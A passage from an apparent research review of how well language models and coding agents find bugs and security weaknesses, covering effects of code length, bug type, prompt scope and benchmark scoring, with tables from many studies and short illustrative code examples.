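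It is unclear how much of LOVA's gain comes from directing the model's attention, since the second network was trained on labelled vulnerabilities and the ordinary prompt involved no such training. In a small trial without that network, the researchers planted a flaw on line 70 of a program. The model flagged lines 18, 82 and 92 instead, but found the flaw when told to pay attention to line 70. It did not flag line 70 in the correct version. These results are encouraging but come from only one program.

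### Why detection falls in longer code

Newer coding agents still do worse with longer code. *WitnessGym* (2026) used only one type of bug, reversed conditions, and asked agents to write a test that exposed each one. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of the bugs with short execution contexts (roughly, the code involved in reaching the bug) and 52% of those with long ones. The extra code in these longer contexts is relevant, so the agent has more steps to work out as well as more to read. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that Codex and Claude Code tended to miss vulnerabilities in longer files. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found very low repair rates with 64,000 tokens of context.

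Longer code could lower detection by making the reasoning harder, but it could also give the model more lines to mistake for the bug, make it worse at using distant text, or leave too little room for its answer.

The number of candidate lines could have a large effect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of rating each correct line as more suspicious than the real bug. With n correct lines, the chance that the bug still looks the most suspicious is 0.99ⁿ, which falls from about 61% for 50 lines to 5% for 300, even though the model reads every line equally well. The wrong lines that models quoted in the web-vulnerability test fit this explanation. So does a case from Haroon and colleagues, in which a model picked a line in a block of code that could never run instead of the faulty line that moved a simulated car. After such dead code was added, the models in their study still located only 20%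 of the bugs they had located before. But after variables were renamed, which adds no lines, they still located only 29%, so added lines can explain only a small part of the loss.

The number of candidate lines is a weaker explanation for the syntax-error results, since valid Python contains few things that resemble a missing colon. Several older models probably used long inputs poorly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 14% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and masking kept them from attending to the irrelevant text.

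*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the masking test because masking leaves long gaps between token positions that don't occur in training. In the paper's retrieval tests on small models, accuracy was 96% to 99% with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text but 48% to 54% when the same text was masked. However, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one small model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 36%. None of these tests involved finding bugs, so they don't show how much length alone matters for code.

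The syntax-error and web-vulnerability tests both asked for very short answers, so output limits cannot explain the declines in those tests. The short formats may have caused a related problem, because a model that must answer in one line cannot work through a long file in writing. Output limits matter more for models with extended reasoning, although a higher limit helped Bayer and colleagues' trained model only slightly.

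Models may also stop searching before they reach a length limit. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B detected 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, 55% in files with three and 44% in files with five. If longer files contain more bugs, stopping early would lower the detection rate even when each bug is equally easy to find.

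## Real project bugs that span lines, functions and files

Researchers have less control over bugs from a project's history than over planted ones. They collect these bugs by finding a change in which a developer fixed something, taking the code from just before that change, and treating the edited lines as the bug's location. In bugs collected this way, the type varies together with the number of lines involved and how widely they are spread across the code. A missing check often needs one new line in one function, while a mismatch between two parts of a program may need edits in several files. If a model finds more of the missing checks, the reason could be the bug's type, the number of faulty lines, or how much code the model had to read.

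Even the type can depend on how the developer fixed the bug. Suppose two Python files contain these functions:

```python
# accounts.py
def find_user(name):
    return users.get(name)

# letters.py
def greeting(name):
    return "Dear " + find_user(name).title
```

If no user has the given name, `users.get` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and `greeting` crashes. One developer might fix this by adding a check for `None` to `greeting`, and another by making `find_user` return a default user. A researcher who classifies bugs by their fixes would record the same bug as a missing check in `letters.py` in the first case and as a wrong return value in `accounts.py` in the second.

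### Python bugs of nine types, shown one function at a time

Ilić Vulićević (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection*, tested two small models that run on a laptop, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, on 349 bugs from 17 Python projects. The bugs come from BugsInPy, a public collection of 501 real bugs. The other 152 were excluded because the source file was no longer available, the faulty line could not be found in it, or the line was not inside a function or class. In each prompt, Ilić Vulićević gave the model one function, told it that the function had a bug, and asked it to find the bug and explain the fix.

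The table leaves out two types that have only six bugs between them.

| Type of bug | Bugs | Llama 3.2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong `None` check | 79 | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Return value | 78 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Error handling | 16 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Conditional logic | 55 | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Indexing | 44 | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Loop logic | 11 | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Complex, with several interacting parts | 60 | 21.7% | 16.7% |

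The gap in detection rates between `None` checks and complex bugs is too large to put down to chance. Llama 3.2's Wilson intervals are roughly 48% to 70% for `None` checks and 13% to 34% for complex bugs. The two models tended to identify the same bugs. Of the 349 bugs, both models identified 126, neither identified 169, and only one identified the remaining 54.

The scoring was crude because it counted an answer as correct if it contained at least one word that the real fix had introduced. A model could therefore pass while describing the wrong problem, or fail because it described the right one in other words. A manual check of 50 answers mostly agreed with the automatic labels. Ilić Vulićević treats the rates as a lower bound, but they could also be too high, because the matching was loose and the models were told that a bug existed. For instance, advice to check for `None` suits many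 Python functions, so a model could do well on that type of bug without working out where the `None` comes from.

Nearly half of the answers counted as "partial" because they used a word such as "bug" or "error" without a matching keyword. The prompt had already told the models there was a bug, so these answers are not evidence that the models noticed one.

Showing one function at a time matters most for complex bugs. In the example above, a model that sees only `greeting` cannot know whether `find_user` can return `None`. It can guess, because forgetting this check is a common mistake, but it has no similar basis for guessing when a bug depends on an unusual agreement between two functions. When a fix changed several lines, the prompt contained only the function around the first changed line, so the code needed to identify the bug may have been missing. The detection rate for complex bugs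 may therefore be low because the bugs are harder to understand, because the prompts left out necessary code, or both.

Showing the models more code would not by itself have settled this, because in preliminary trials with whole files they tended to summarise the file instead of looking for the bug. A better test would give a model the same complex bugs twice, once with the single function and once with the related functions added.

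Results also varied by project. The models identified about 70% of the bugs from Black, a code formatter, and 29% of those from Luigi, a tool for running chains of data-processing tasks. If some projects have more complex bugs than others, part of the difference in detection rates between bug types could be due to the project.

### The number of faulty lines

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* reports results by the number of faulty lines. Its four models received a Java file and had to list the faulty lines. The files came from HumanEval-Java, which has 163 bugs planted in small programs, and Defects4J, which has 395 real bugs from six open-source projects.

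Each model tried each bug 13 times, and an answer counted only if it named every faulty line and no others. The main measure, Pass@10, estimates the chance that at least one answer in ten is right. If c of the 13 answers were right, it equals

1 − C(13 − c, 10) / C(13, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that was right once in 13 attempts scores 1 − 66/286, or 77%, so the measure is generous to a model that is usually wrong.

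These are simple averages of the four models' published scores, with the number of files in brackets:

| Faulty lines in the file | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, with a bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% (102) | 8% (198) | 30% (198) |
| 2 | 47% (40) | 4% (83) | 11% (83) |
| 3 | 27% (13) | 1% (42) | 2% (42) |
| 4 or more | 49% (8) | 0% (106) | 1% (106) |

The scoring itself produces much of this decline, because a model has more chances to get something wrong when it must name more lines. If a model had a 64% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, it would get two lines right 41% of the time and three lines 26% of the time. The observed figures for HumanEval-Java are 47% and 27%. The same calculation for Defects4J with a bug report turns 30% into 9% for two lines and 3% for three, against an observed 11% and 2%. It is only a rough model,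 since finding one faulty line often helps with the next. But the results give little reason to think that each line of a multi-line bug is harder to find than the line of a one-line bug. (The 49% in the last row comes from only eight files.)

The number of faulty lines also cannot explain the gap between the two collections. Even for one-line bugs, the models scored 64% on HumanEval-Java and 8% on Defects4J when given only the code. The gap remains when partial credit is counted, since GPT-4.1 mini named an average of 78% of each bug's faulty lines in HumanEval-Java and 13% in Defects4J. Real project files are usually longer than exercises, their purpose is harder to infer, and their bugs had already got past the developers. Any of these differences might contribute to the gap, but these results do not show how much each one matters.

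Giving the models a bug report raised each one's overall Pass@10 on Defects4J to about three or four times its previous level. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from 5.8% to 23.9%. A report describes a failure someone has seen, so a model can look for code that would cause that failure instead of judging every line. A programmer checking for unknown bugs has no report, so the code-only column is closer to that situation, although even there the models already had the right file.

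How widely a bug spreads through a program may matter more than how many lines it occupies. In *Improving LLM-Based Fault Localization with External Memory and Project Context*, Yeo, Ryu and Baik (2025) compared how two systems, AutoFL and SoapFL, performed on different projects in Defects4J. Both systems use a language model to search a project for the cause of a failed test. Both did well on most of the projects but much worse on Closure, a JavaScript compiler. Bugs in Closure involve an average of 78.6 classes (the units into which Java code is divided), compared with 26.6 in Chart, a charting library. Chart has slightly more lines of code than Closure, so total size does not explain the difference.

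Closure's bugs are also difficult because understanding a failed test can mean comparing two syntax trees, the structures that compilers build from code. When Yeo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of the project and its classes, along with advice drawn from earlier attempts, it located 27.6% more faulty methods on complex projects than the existing systems. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the model not knowing how the project works.

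### Repairs with the right files in the prompt

Most evidence on bugs in large projects comes from repair tests in which the model is given a bug report. Raju and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Each task has a bug report and tests that check the fix.

Raju and colleagues first ran models as coding agents. GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 30% and Qwen3-32B 15%. The agents read the projects in small pieces, and a typical run stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens in total. Failed runs tended to be longer, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the accumulated text worsened the models' performance or hard issues take more steps.

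They then removed the need to search on the same tasks by putting every file that the real fix had changed, along with other code from the project, into a 64,000-token prompt and asking for a patch in one answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% of the tasks, and GPT-5-nano resolved none.

Length may not be the only reason GPT-5-nano fell from 31% to zero. The agent could run the code and correct its mistakes, whereas in the second test the model had one chance to write a patch in a strict format. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. In some of these cases, a model may have understood the bug and still written a patch that could not work.

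Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, obtained very different results from long prompts. They gave GPT-5-mini all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with one answer per task and no tools, and varied which files they included:

| Files in the prompt | Average files | Average tokens in files | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
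| None, only the bug report | 0 | 0 | 3.6% |
| Files changed in the real fix | 1.25 | 12,131 | 56.2% |
| Those files and files linked to them by imports | 18.12 | 96,237 | 59.4% |
| Those files and others chosen by a model | 8.54 | 58,273 | 60.6% |

Adding tens of thousands of tokens did not lower the repair rate. A few very large projects inflate the average lengths, but even with outliers removed, the import-linked files had a median of about 54,000 tokens. So prompts about as long as those Raju and colleagues used do not always cause a collapse. GPT-5-mini is a stronger model than GPT-5-nano, and it could make search-and-replace edits, which don't require line numbers. The prompt also listed the files that needed changes separately from the background files.

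Sepidband and colleagues repeated the comparison in 20 settings that differed in which functions and lines the prompt pointed out. Adding import-linked files improved the result in 14 settings, and adding model-chosen files improved it in 19. In one setting, however, where the prompt marked the faulty functions and lines, import-linked files reduced the number of resolved tasks from 299 to 284. Some of that drop may be chance, because each task was attempted only once. Model-chosen files did better partly because there were fewer of them, but the model also had access to the location of the real fix, which a working programmer would not have.

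GPT-5-mini resolved fewer tasks in 7 of 12 settings when the prompt marked each faulty line and the ten lines on either side of it than when no lines were marked. In the worst case, the number of resolved tasks fell from 297 to 276. When the prompt contained only the files that needed changes, marking exactly the right lines raised the rate only from 56.2% to 56.4%. Finding the line was probably not the main obstacle for this model when it had a bug report and the right file.

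That result probably would not carry over to a search for unknown bugs, because in a repair test the model starts with a report that something is wrong, which usually describes the symptom. A successful repair at 96,000 tokens shows that a model can use a long prompt when it has a bug report, but not that it would have found the bug without one. As in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a failed repair does not prove that the model missed the bug, and there is no false-alarm rate.

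### Searching a project without a bug report

An agent can search a project instead of reading it all at once, which could avoid the effect of length. Searching could also shift the difficulty to deciding what to read and when to stop. To test this, researchers have to withhold both the bug report and the list of relevant files from the agent.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed the issue report, but the instructions in their benchmark, Active-SWE, still name the files to inspect, which are the ones the real fix changed. In the simpler tasks, the median project has 910 files and the median fix changes one, so the agent can skip most of the search.

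In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, averaging 57,000 lines each, and collected 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents had to report any bugs they could find, first in one session per project and then in 740 sessions that each covered a small group of files but still let the agent read the rest of the project.

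The findings per session in this table are calculated from the published totals.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna, findings per session | GPT-5.6 Luna, detection rate | Claude Sonnet 5, findings per session | Claude Sonnet 5, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per project | 3.3 | 0.9% | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| 740 sessions, short prompt | 2.5 | 5.8% | 2.2 | 5.3% |
| 740 sessions, with file contents and notes on the project | 3.7 | 7.6% | 4.7 | 7.9% |

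The agents reported only a few bugs per session, whether they were assigned an entire project or a handful of files. The average project had 123 of the recorded bugs, so an agent that stopped after three or four reports would miss nearly all of them. Even if all 65 of Luna's single-session findings had matched recorded bugs, its detection rate would have been under 3%. Length lowered detection here largely because the agents did not search longer when they had more code to search. Splitting the work made them keep searching, but the full method cost about 15 times as much as single sessions for Luna and 4.5 times as much for Sonnet 5.

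More reasoning effort within each session also helped, raising Luna's detection rate from 5.3% at its lowest setting to 17.3% at its highest. The best run, by the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, reached 20.8% and cost $1,185. Across models, the detection rate rose almost in step with the number of findings.

These rates apply only to bugs that the maintainers fixed, and no one knows how many others the projects contain. With the full method, at most 8.1% of a model's findings matched a recorded bug, but a panel of models tried to reproduce a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts where both reached one. The recorded set also contains errors, and a manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries.

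Agents also miss bugs in files they have opened. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a proposed change to review, which narrows the search. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Larger changes lowered the odds of detection. The size of the whole project had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the size of the change, so agents can evidently ignore most of a large project when they know where to start.

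The agents in Paina and colleagues' test also reported a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

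These are shares of each list, not detection rates by type, but they suggest that agents are better at spotting a line that looks wrong than at noticing that a line is missing. Suppose a program is supposed to open three image formats but has code for only two. The code for both may be correct, and only someone who knows about the third format will notice the gap. A missing `None` check is also missing code, but it follows a familiar pattern, which may be why even the small models in Ilić Vulićević's test often suggested it.

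The maintainers' bugs were also more likely to appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, against 4.7% of the agents' findings) or to need someone to check the program's output (3.8% against 0.7%). An agent that mainly reads code is unlikely to notice these. Different models tended to miss the same bugs. If Luna found a recorded bug in all nine runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% if Luna never found it.

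## Security flaws by weakness type and by how much code the model sees

Many security flaws are omissions, such as a missing check on who may open a file, while others are a single unsafe line. "Security" therefore covers a wider variety of bugs than "data race" or "syntax error", so a single detection rate for all security bugs is hard to interpret.

### How weaknesses are classed

The CWE catalogue numbers types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). A separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers the individual flaws found in particular products, such as a SQL injection in one version of a web shop.

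Some weaknesses leave a visible pattern in the code. The database query shown earlier joins a user's text directly to a command, and a reader can see the danger in that line alone. This function, simplified from an example in DeLancey (2025), in *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection*, has no such line:

```python
def get_report(request):
    report = load_report(request.GET.get("id"))
    return JsonResponse(report.to_dict())
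```

A function that sends visitors whichever report they ask for is correct if the reports are public. If each report belongs to one customer, the same code lacks an authorisation check, and any visitor can read other people's reports.

Weaknesses also differ in how much a reader has to know before being sure that the flaw is real:

| Weakness | Number | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
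| SQL injection | CWE-89 | Whether outside text reaches the query, and whether anything makes it safe first |
| Null-pointer dereference | CWE-476 | Whether the pointer can be null at that line |
| Use-after-free | CWE-416 | Whether an earlier call released the memory |
| Unreleased resource | CWE-772 | Whether the program releases the resource on every path |
| Missing authorisation | CWE-862 | Who is supposed to have access |

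Reading more code can answer every question in the table except the last, which depends on what the program's owners intended.

### Vulnerable files and their repaired versions

In *From Large to Mammoth* (2025), Lin and Mohaisen gave whole files to models from 2023 and 2024 and asked whether each file was vulnerable. Their Java set has 140 files, each in two versions, from just before and just after a security fix. The error rates on repaired files in this table are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

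| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Errors on repaired files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 78% | 91% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 70% | 100% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 49% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 20% |

Only CodeGemma flagged clearly more of the vulnerable files than of the repaired ones. Lin and Mohaisen counted replies with no clear verdict as wrong, so LLaMA-2 did not necessarily call every repaired file vulnerable. It gave a clear verdict on 71% of the vulnerable files, and nearly all of those verdicts were "vulnerable". Results were worse on 200 C and C++ files, where the model with the best F1 score, Gemma 7B, flagged 42% of the vulnerable files and got every repaired file wrong.

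Some of the apparent misses may be labelling mistakes. The 140 Java files come from only 74 vulnerabilities, because one fix often edits several files, and not all of those files contain the flaw. The paper's example of a vulnerable file is a unit test that checks how a library reads a list of numbers. A model that calls this file safe is probably right, but its answer is scored as a miss. When Lin and Mohaisen counted a vulnerability as detected if the model flagged at least one of its files, GPT-4's detection rate rose from 38% to 51%.

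Gemma 7B flagged 38% of the vulnerable files when its input was limited to 2,048 tokens, and 78% when the limit was 8,192. But the share of replies with a clear verdict also rose, from 54% to 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model giving a clear verdict more often, so the result is only weak evidence that seeing more code helped it recognise flaws.

The comparison has no detection rates by weakness type. The researchers asked the models to identify each of the 140 flaws, and no model identified more than one correctly. But the prompt asked for a CVE number and a short description. Giving the number requires remembering the flaw's published record, which is much harder than recognising, say, an SQL injection.

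### Rates by weakness type

*Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, December 2023) compared eight weakness types using 48 handwritten programs, three vulnerable and three repaired for each type. When GPT-4 was given solved examples, it got at least five of the six programs right for every type with the best prompt for that type. With the best plain question and no examples, it got only three of six right for path traversal and three of six for command injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a system command.

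Six programs are too few to rank the weakness types, and the researchers picked the best of 17 prompts after seeing the results. The high scores also were not repeated on real projects. On 15 flaws published in 2023, after the models' training data ended, all the models made mistakes and often called the repaired code vulnerable.

The study is best known for testing whether small edits changed the models' answers. It had 228 test cases, including the edited programs. According to the abstract, renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, led to wrong answers in "26% and 17% of cases, respectively". The 26% may be PaLM2's error rate across all the edits rather than the effect of renaming, because the sentence also names two models, PaLM2 and GPT-4, and the body of the paper gives 17% as GPT-4's figure.

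When Ullah and colleagues renamed unsafe functions "non_vulnerable", CodeLlama 34B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 9 of 12 programs. GPT-4, with its best example-based prompt, changed none of its answers. But when they added a function that normally makes input safe, without fixing the flaw, GPT-4 went from right to wrong on 5 of 9 programs. Both models seem to have relied partly on names that usually go with safe code.

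*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* reports newer results for five memory and resource weaknesses in C and C++, based on 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The six models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B. Error rates were similar for most of the weaknesses, but unreleased resources were an exception. The models flagged 75% of the functions with this flaw, the highest detection rate of the five, but also flagged 73% of the functions without it.

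The models barely distinguished flawed functions from safe ones, probably because one function may open a file and another may close it. When the code they were given didn't include the closing step, the models tended to treat the file as never closed.

### Injection and missing authorisation in real web applications

DeLancey describes a test by Semgrep, a company that sells a static analyser and sponsored the article. Semgrep's researchers ran two coding agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications and checked more than 400 reported flaws by hand. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, or 14% of its reports. OpenAI's Codex, using o4-mini, found 21, or 18% of its reports.

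Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, varied by weakness type. For Claude Code, 22% of missing authorisation reports were real, compared with 5% of SQL injection reports. None of Codex's cross-site scripting reports was real. DeLancey calls these figures "true positive rates", a term that usually means detection rates. The test can't measure detection rates because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contain.

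The order is surprising at first, because an unsafe query is visible in the code and a missing permission check is not. DeLancey's explanation is that the agents recognise risky-looking patterns but have trouble following data through a program. Claude Code often recommended rewriting queries that were already safe, which is consistent with this.

As in the earlier base-rate example, the gap could also arise simply because one flaw is more common than the other. Suppose an agent flags 80% of flawed places and 10% of safe ones, whatever the weakness:

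| | Places to check | Flawed places | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 200 | 2 | 1.6 | about 20 | 7% |
| Pages with private data | 200 | 10 | 8 | 19 | 30% |

These invented numbers produce a gap much like the one Semgrep found, even though the agent is equally good at both tasks. Widely used web applications may well have few SQL injections left, since standard database libraries make them easy to avoid. Semgrep's results therefore do not establish that models are better at detecting missing authorisation than injection.

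The agents' reports also changed from run to run. Three runs of the same prompt on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. A developer therefore cannot assume that a flaw missing from a later scan has been fixed.

### The whole file or only the faulty function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests how much the amount of code matters. It uses two operating system flaws that Anthropic had announced as discoveries of its Claude Mythos model, one in OpenBSD's networking code and the other in FreeBSD's file-sharing code. Semgrep asked five other models to find each flaw, first in the whole file and then in only the function that contained it. Each model had eight attempts at each task.

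The table counts the attempts in which the model's main finding was the known flaw, with at least part of the correct explanation.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
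| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

(DeepSeek's row leaves out an OpenBSD attempt that described the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe, and a FreeBSD attempt missing from Semgrep's totals.)

Overall, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts with the whole file and 55 of 80 with the function alone. The contrast was greatest for Opus 4.6, which never succeeded with the whole file but succeeded in all 16 attempts with the function alone. It could evidently recognise both flaws, at least in part, but did not report either as its main finding when given the whole file.

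Models that failed to detect the flaw in a whole file sometimes still mentioned the faulty function. In seven of its eight attempts on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned that function after reporting a different problem. Qwen did the same in seven attempts on the OpenBSD file. If a mention anywhere in the answer counted as a detection, the whole-file total would rise from 3 to 21 of 80. Part of the difficulty was therefore deciding which of several suspicious functions was the real problem.

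Giving a model only the faulty function removes the need to choose which function to examine, which is a large part of the work in a real search. It also makes credit for naming the right location meaningless, since there is only one function to name. Gemini called the FreeBSD function vulnerable in all eight attempts but never explained how the flaw worked, so those answers are weak evidence that it found anything.

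A program could split a file into functions and ask the model about each one. The useful measure would then be how many safe functions the model flags, but Semgrep does not report results for safe functions or repaired versions. Semgrep recommends using a static analyser to select suspicious functions for a model to examine. The results are consistent with that advice, although Semgrep sells such an analyser and has an interest in the conclusion.

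Two flaws are also too few to estimate what share of similar flaws a model would find, no matter how many times it attempts each one. The failures don't show that language models in general can't find such flaws, because Mythos found both.

In a separate experiment, Sovrano and colleagues also found a gain when they split web files without revealing where the flaws were. The gain averaged about 12 percentage points, far less than in Semgrep's test. The flaws and models were different, but the comparison suggests that much of Semgrep's gain may come from choosing the right function in advance.

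### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A model shown a single function can also call it vulnerable for the wrong reason. This example is simplified from one in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, where `e` is an entry in a cache:

```c
cache_remove(cache, key);  /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e);
    audit_log(e->name);
}
```

The flaw is in the last statement, which reads `e->name` after the program has released `e`. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but placed it at `e->refs`, two lines earlier. It relied on the comment and treated `cache_remove` as releasing the entry, but that function only removes the entry's key from an index. A verdict task would count this as a detection, but a developer who followed the explanation would change the wrong line.

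Two security experts read four models' answers on 64 pairs of functions to find out how common such cases are. One function in each pair contained a use-after-free, and the other was its repaired version. The first and third columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs with only the vulnerable version flagged | Vulnerable functions with the right weakness named |
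|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 69% | 49% | about 25% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 56% | 38% | about 23% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 64% | 46% | about 22% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | about 66% | 74% | about 8% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but identified a use-after-free in only 16%, so it found the right weakness in less than a quarter of the vulnerable functions it flagged. It probably flagged most of the others because it suspected a different problem.

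That fraction may somewhat underestimate real detections, because a flaw's cause and its result can have different CWE numbers. A model that described a real reference-counting mistake without saying that it led to a use-after-free might have received no credit for the weakness type. But in 44% of the pairs, GPT-5.5 flagged both the flawed and the repaired function, so its verdict in those pairs did not depend on whether the flaw was present.

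The audit of hardware code described earlier found far fewer wrong explanations, so no single correction for overstated detections would work for every test.

Showing the models one function at a time probably contributed to the errors. Between 19% and 34% of their answers relied on claims about other code or project rules that they couldn't check from the prompt. For example, Sonnet 5 called one Linux function safe, claiming that the kernel always passes it a valid pointer. It also cited outside knowledge, such as published CVE records, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

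*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* also describes an automatic check that works on a larger scale. The model fills in a structured record of each pointer, each operation on it and its state afterwards, such as "allocated" or "freed". A program then compares the record with the code and looks for contradictions. The table gives the share of records that failed four of the checks:

| Check | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
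|---|---|---|
| Lists the relevant variables and operations accurately | 51% | 48% |
| Includes all the operations in its step-by-step account | 31% | 31% |
| Describes each change of state correctly | 39% | 39% |
| Reaches a verdict that follows from its own findings | 64% | 59% |

The paper concludes that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The equal failure rates fit that conclusion, but they could also mean that many of the recorded errors didn't affect the verdict. For instance, leaving an unrelated pointer out of the list counts as a failure. Some errors may also come from the unfamiliar format, which one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, failed to complete in a quarter of its attempts.

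The researchers tested the checker by planting errors in records, and it rarely raised a false alarm. But they chose records in which the checker had already found no errors or only minor ones, so the test provides little evidence of how often it wrongly rejects sound reasoning. The experts' manual review is a better guide to how many detections are real.

The models often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them would not remove all the false detections. Of 1,468 functions that all six models judged, about half safe, all six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a real flaw than it would be if their errors were independent.

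## Pull-request review by defect category

In a review benchmark, a model gets credit only for a comment that describes the defect, so a correct verdict with a wrong explanation does not count. The hit rate also depends on how researchers decide which defects a pull request contains and whether a free-text comment describes one of them.

### How a comment counts as a hit

Suppose a pull request adds this line, and the benchmark lists one defect in it, a crash when `items` is empty:

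```python
average = total / len(items)
```

The comment "This fails if `items` is empty" is clearly a hit, and "`average` is a vague name" is clearly a miss. "Check the inputs before this calculation" is harder to score because it might lead a developer to the problem but does not identify it.

Older benchmarks scored comments by how many words they shared with a human reviewer's comment. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the judgments of four developers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two word-overlap measures reached 0.21 and 0.27. A language model asked to decide whether a comment identified a particular defect reached 0.73, so the paper used that method.

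Human experts also disagree about what counts as a hit. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three developers sorted 60 comments into hits, other valid suggestions and noise. Any two developers gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments, depending on the pair. A model acting as judge matched the developers' majority label on 72%.

The choice of judge can change a detection rate considerably. When Pereira and colleagues had different models score the same set of comments by GPT-5-mini, the detection rate was 28% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 37% with GPT-5.4. A difference of this size between two benchmarks may therefore be due to the judges rather than the models under test.

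### What reviewers raised and what later proved to be a bug

Benchmarks take their defects from two sources: comments that human reviewers made before a change was merged, and bugs found afterwards. To use the later bugs, researchers look at the lines a fix changed and search the project's history for the pull request that last edited those lines.

Yang and colleagues argue that reviewers' comments are a poor standard. Some are matters of taste, and a model gets no credit for reporting real bugs that reviewers overlooked. MCR-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from reviewers' comments, has both problems. About 65% of its labelled defects concern maintainability, such as unclear names, layout or missing tests. Zheng and colleagues also removed pull requests later found to have introduced a bug, which excludes many of the defects that reviewers missed.

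Bugs found later are more objective, but a pull request with one known bug may contain others that nobody has recorded. The search through the project's history can also lead to the wrong pull request, for example one that only changed a line's indentation. If a fix only adds lines, there is no old line to trace, so this method may leave out many bugs caused by missing checks or other omissions.

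Yang and colleagues built a benchmark with 500 open-source tasks for bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 for bugs that came to light later. They gave each agent a copy of the project and a proposed change, without saying that the change contained a bug, and counted only the five findings the agent ranked as most severe. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later.

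Some of that 15-point gap may come from tracing errors, but the bugs that human reviewers missed are probably also harder to find. A benchmark based only on reviewers' comments may therefore overestimate how well a model would catch those bugs. The agents did even worse on a company's private projects, where more of the bugs required knowledge from outside the change.

### Hit rates by category

MCR-Bench contains 2,269 pull requests in Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C#. Each went through at least two rounds of review, in which reviewers commented and the author submitted revised code. Zheng and colleagues ran a language model three times to extract the defects from these discussions and kept only the pull requests on which all three runs agreed. Developers then checked the results. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some less clear-cut defects.

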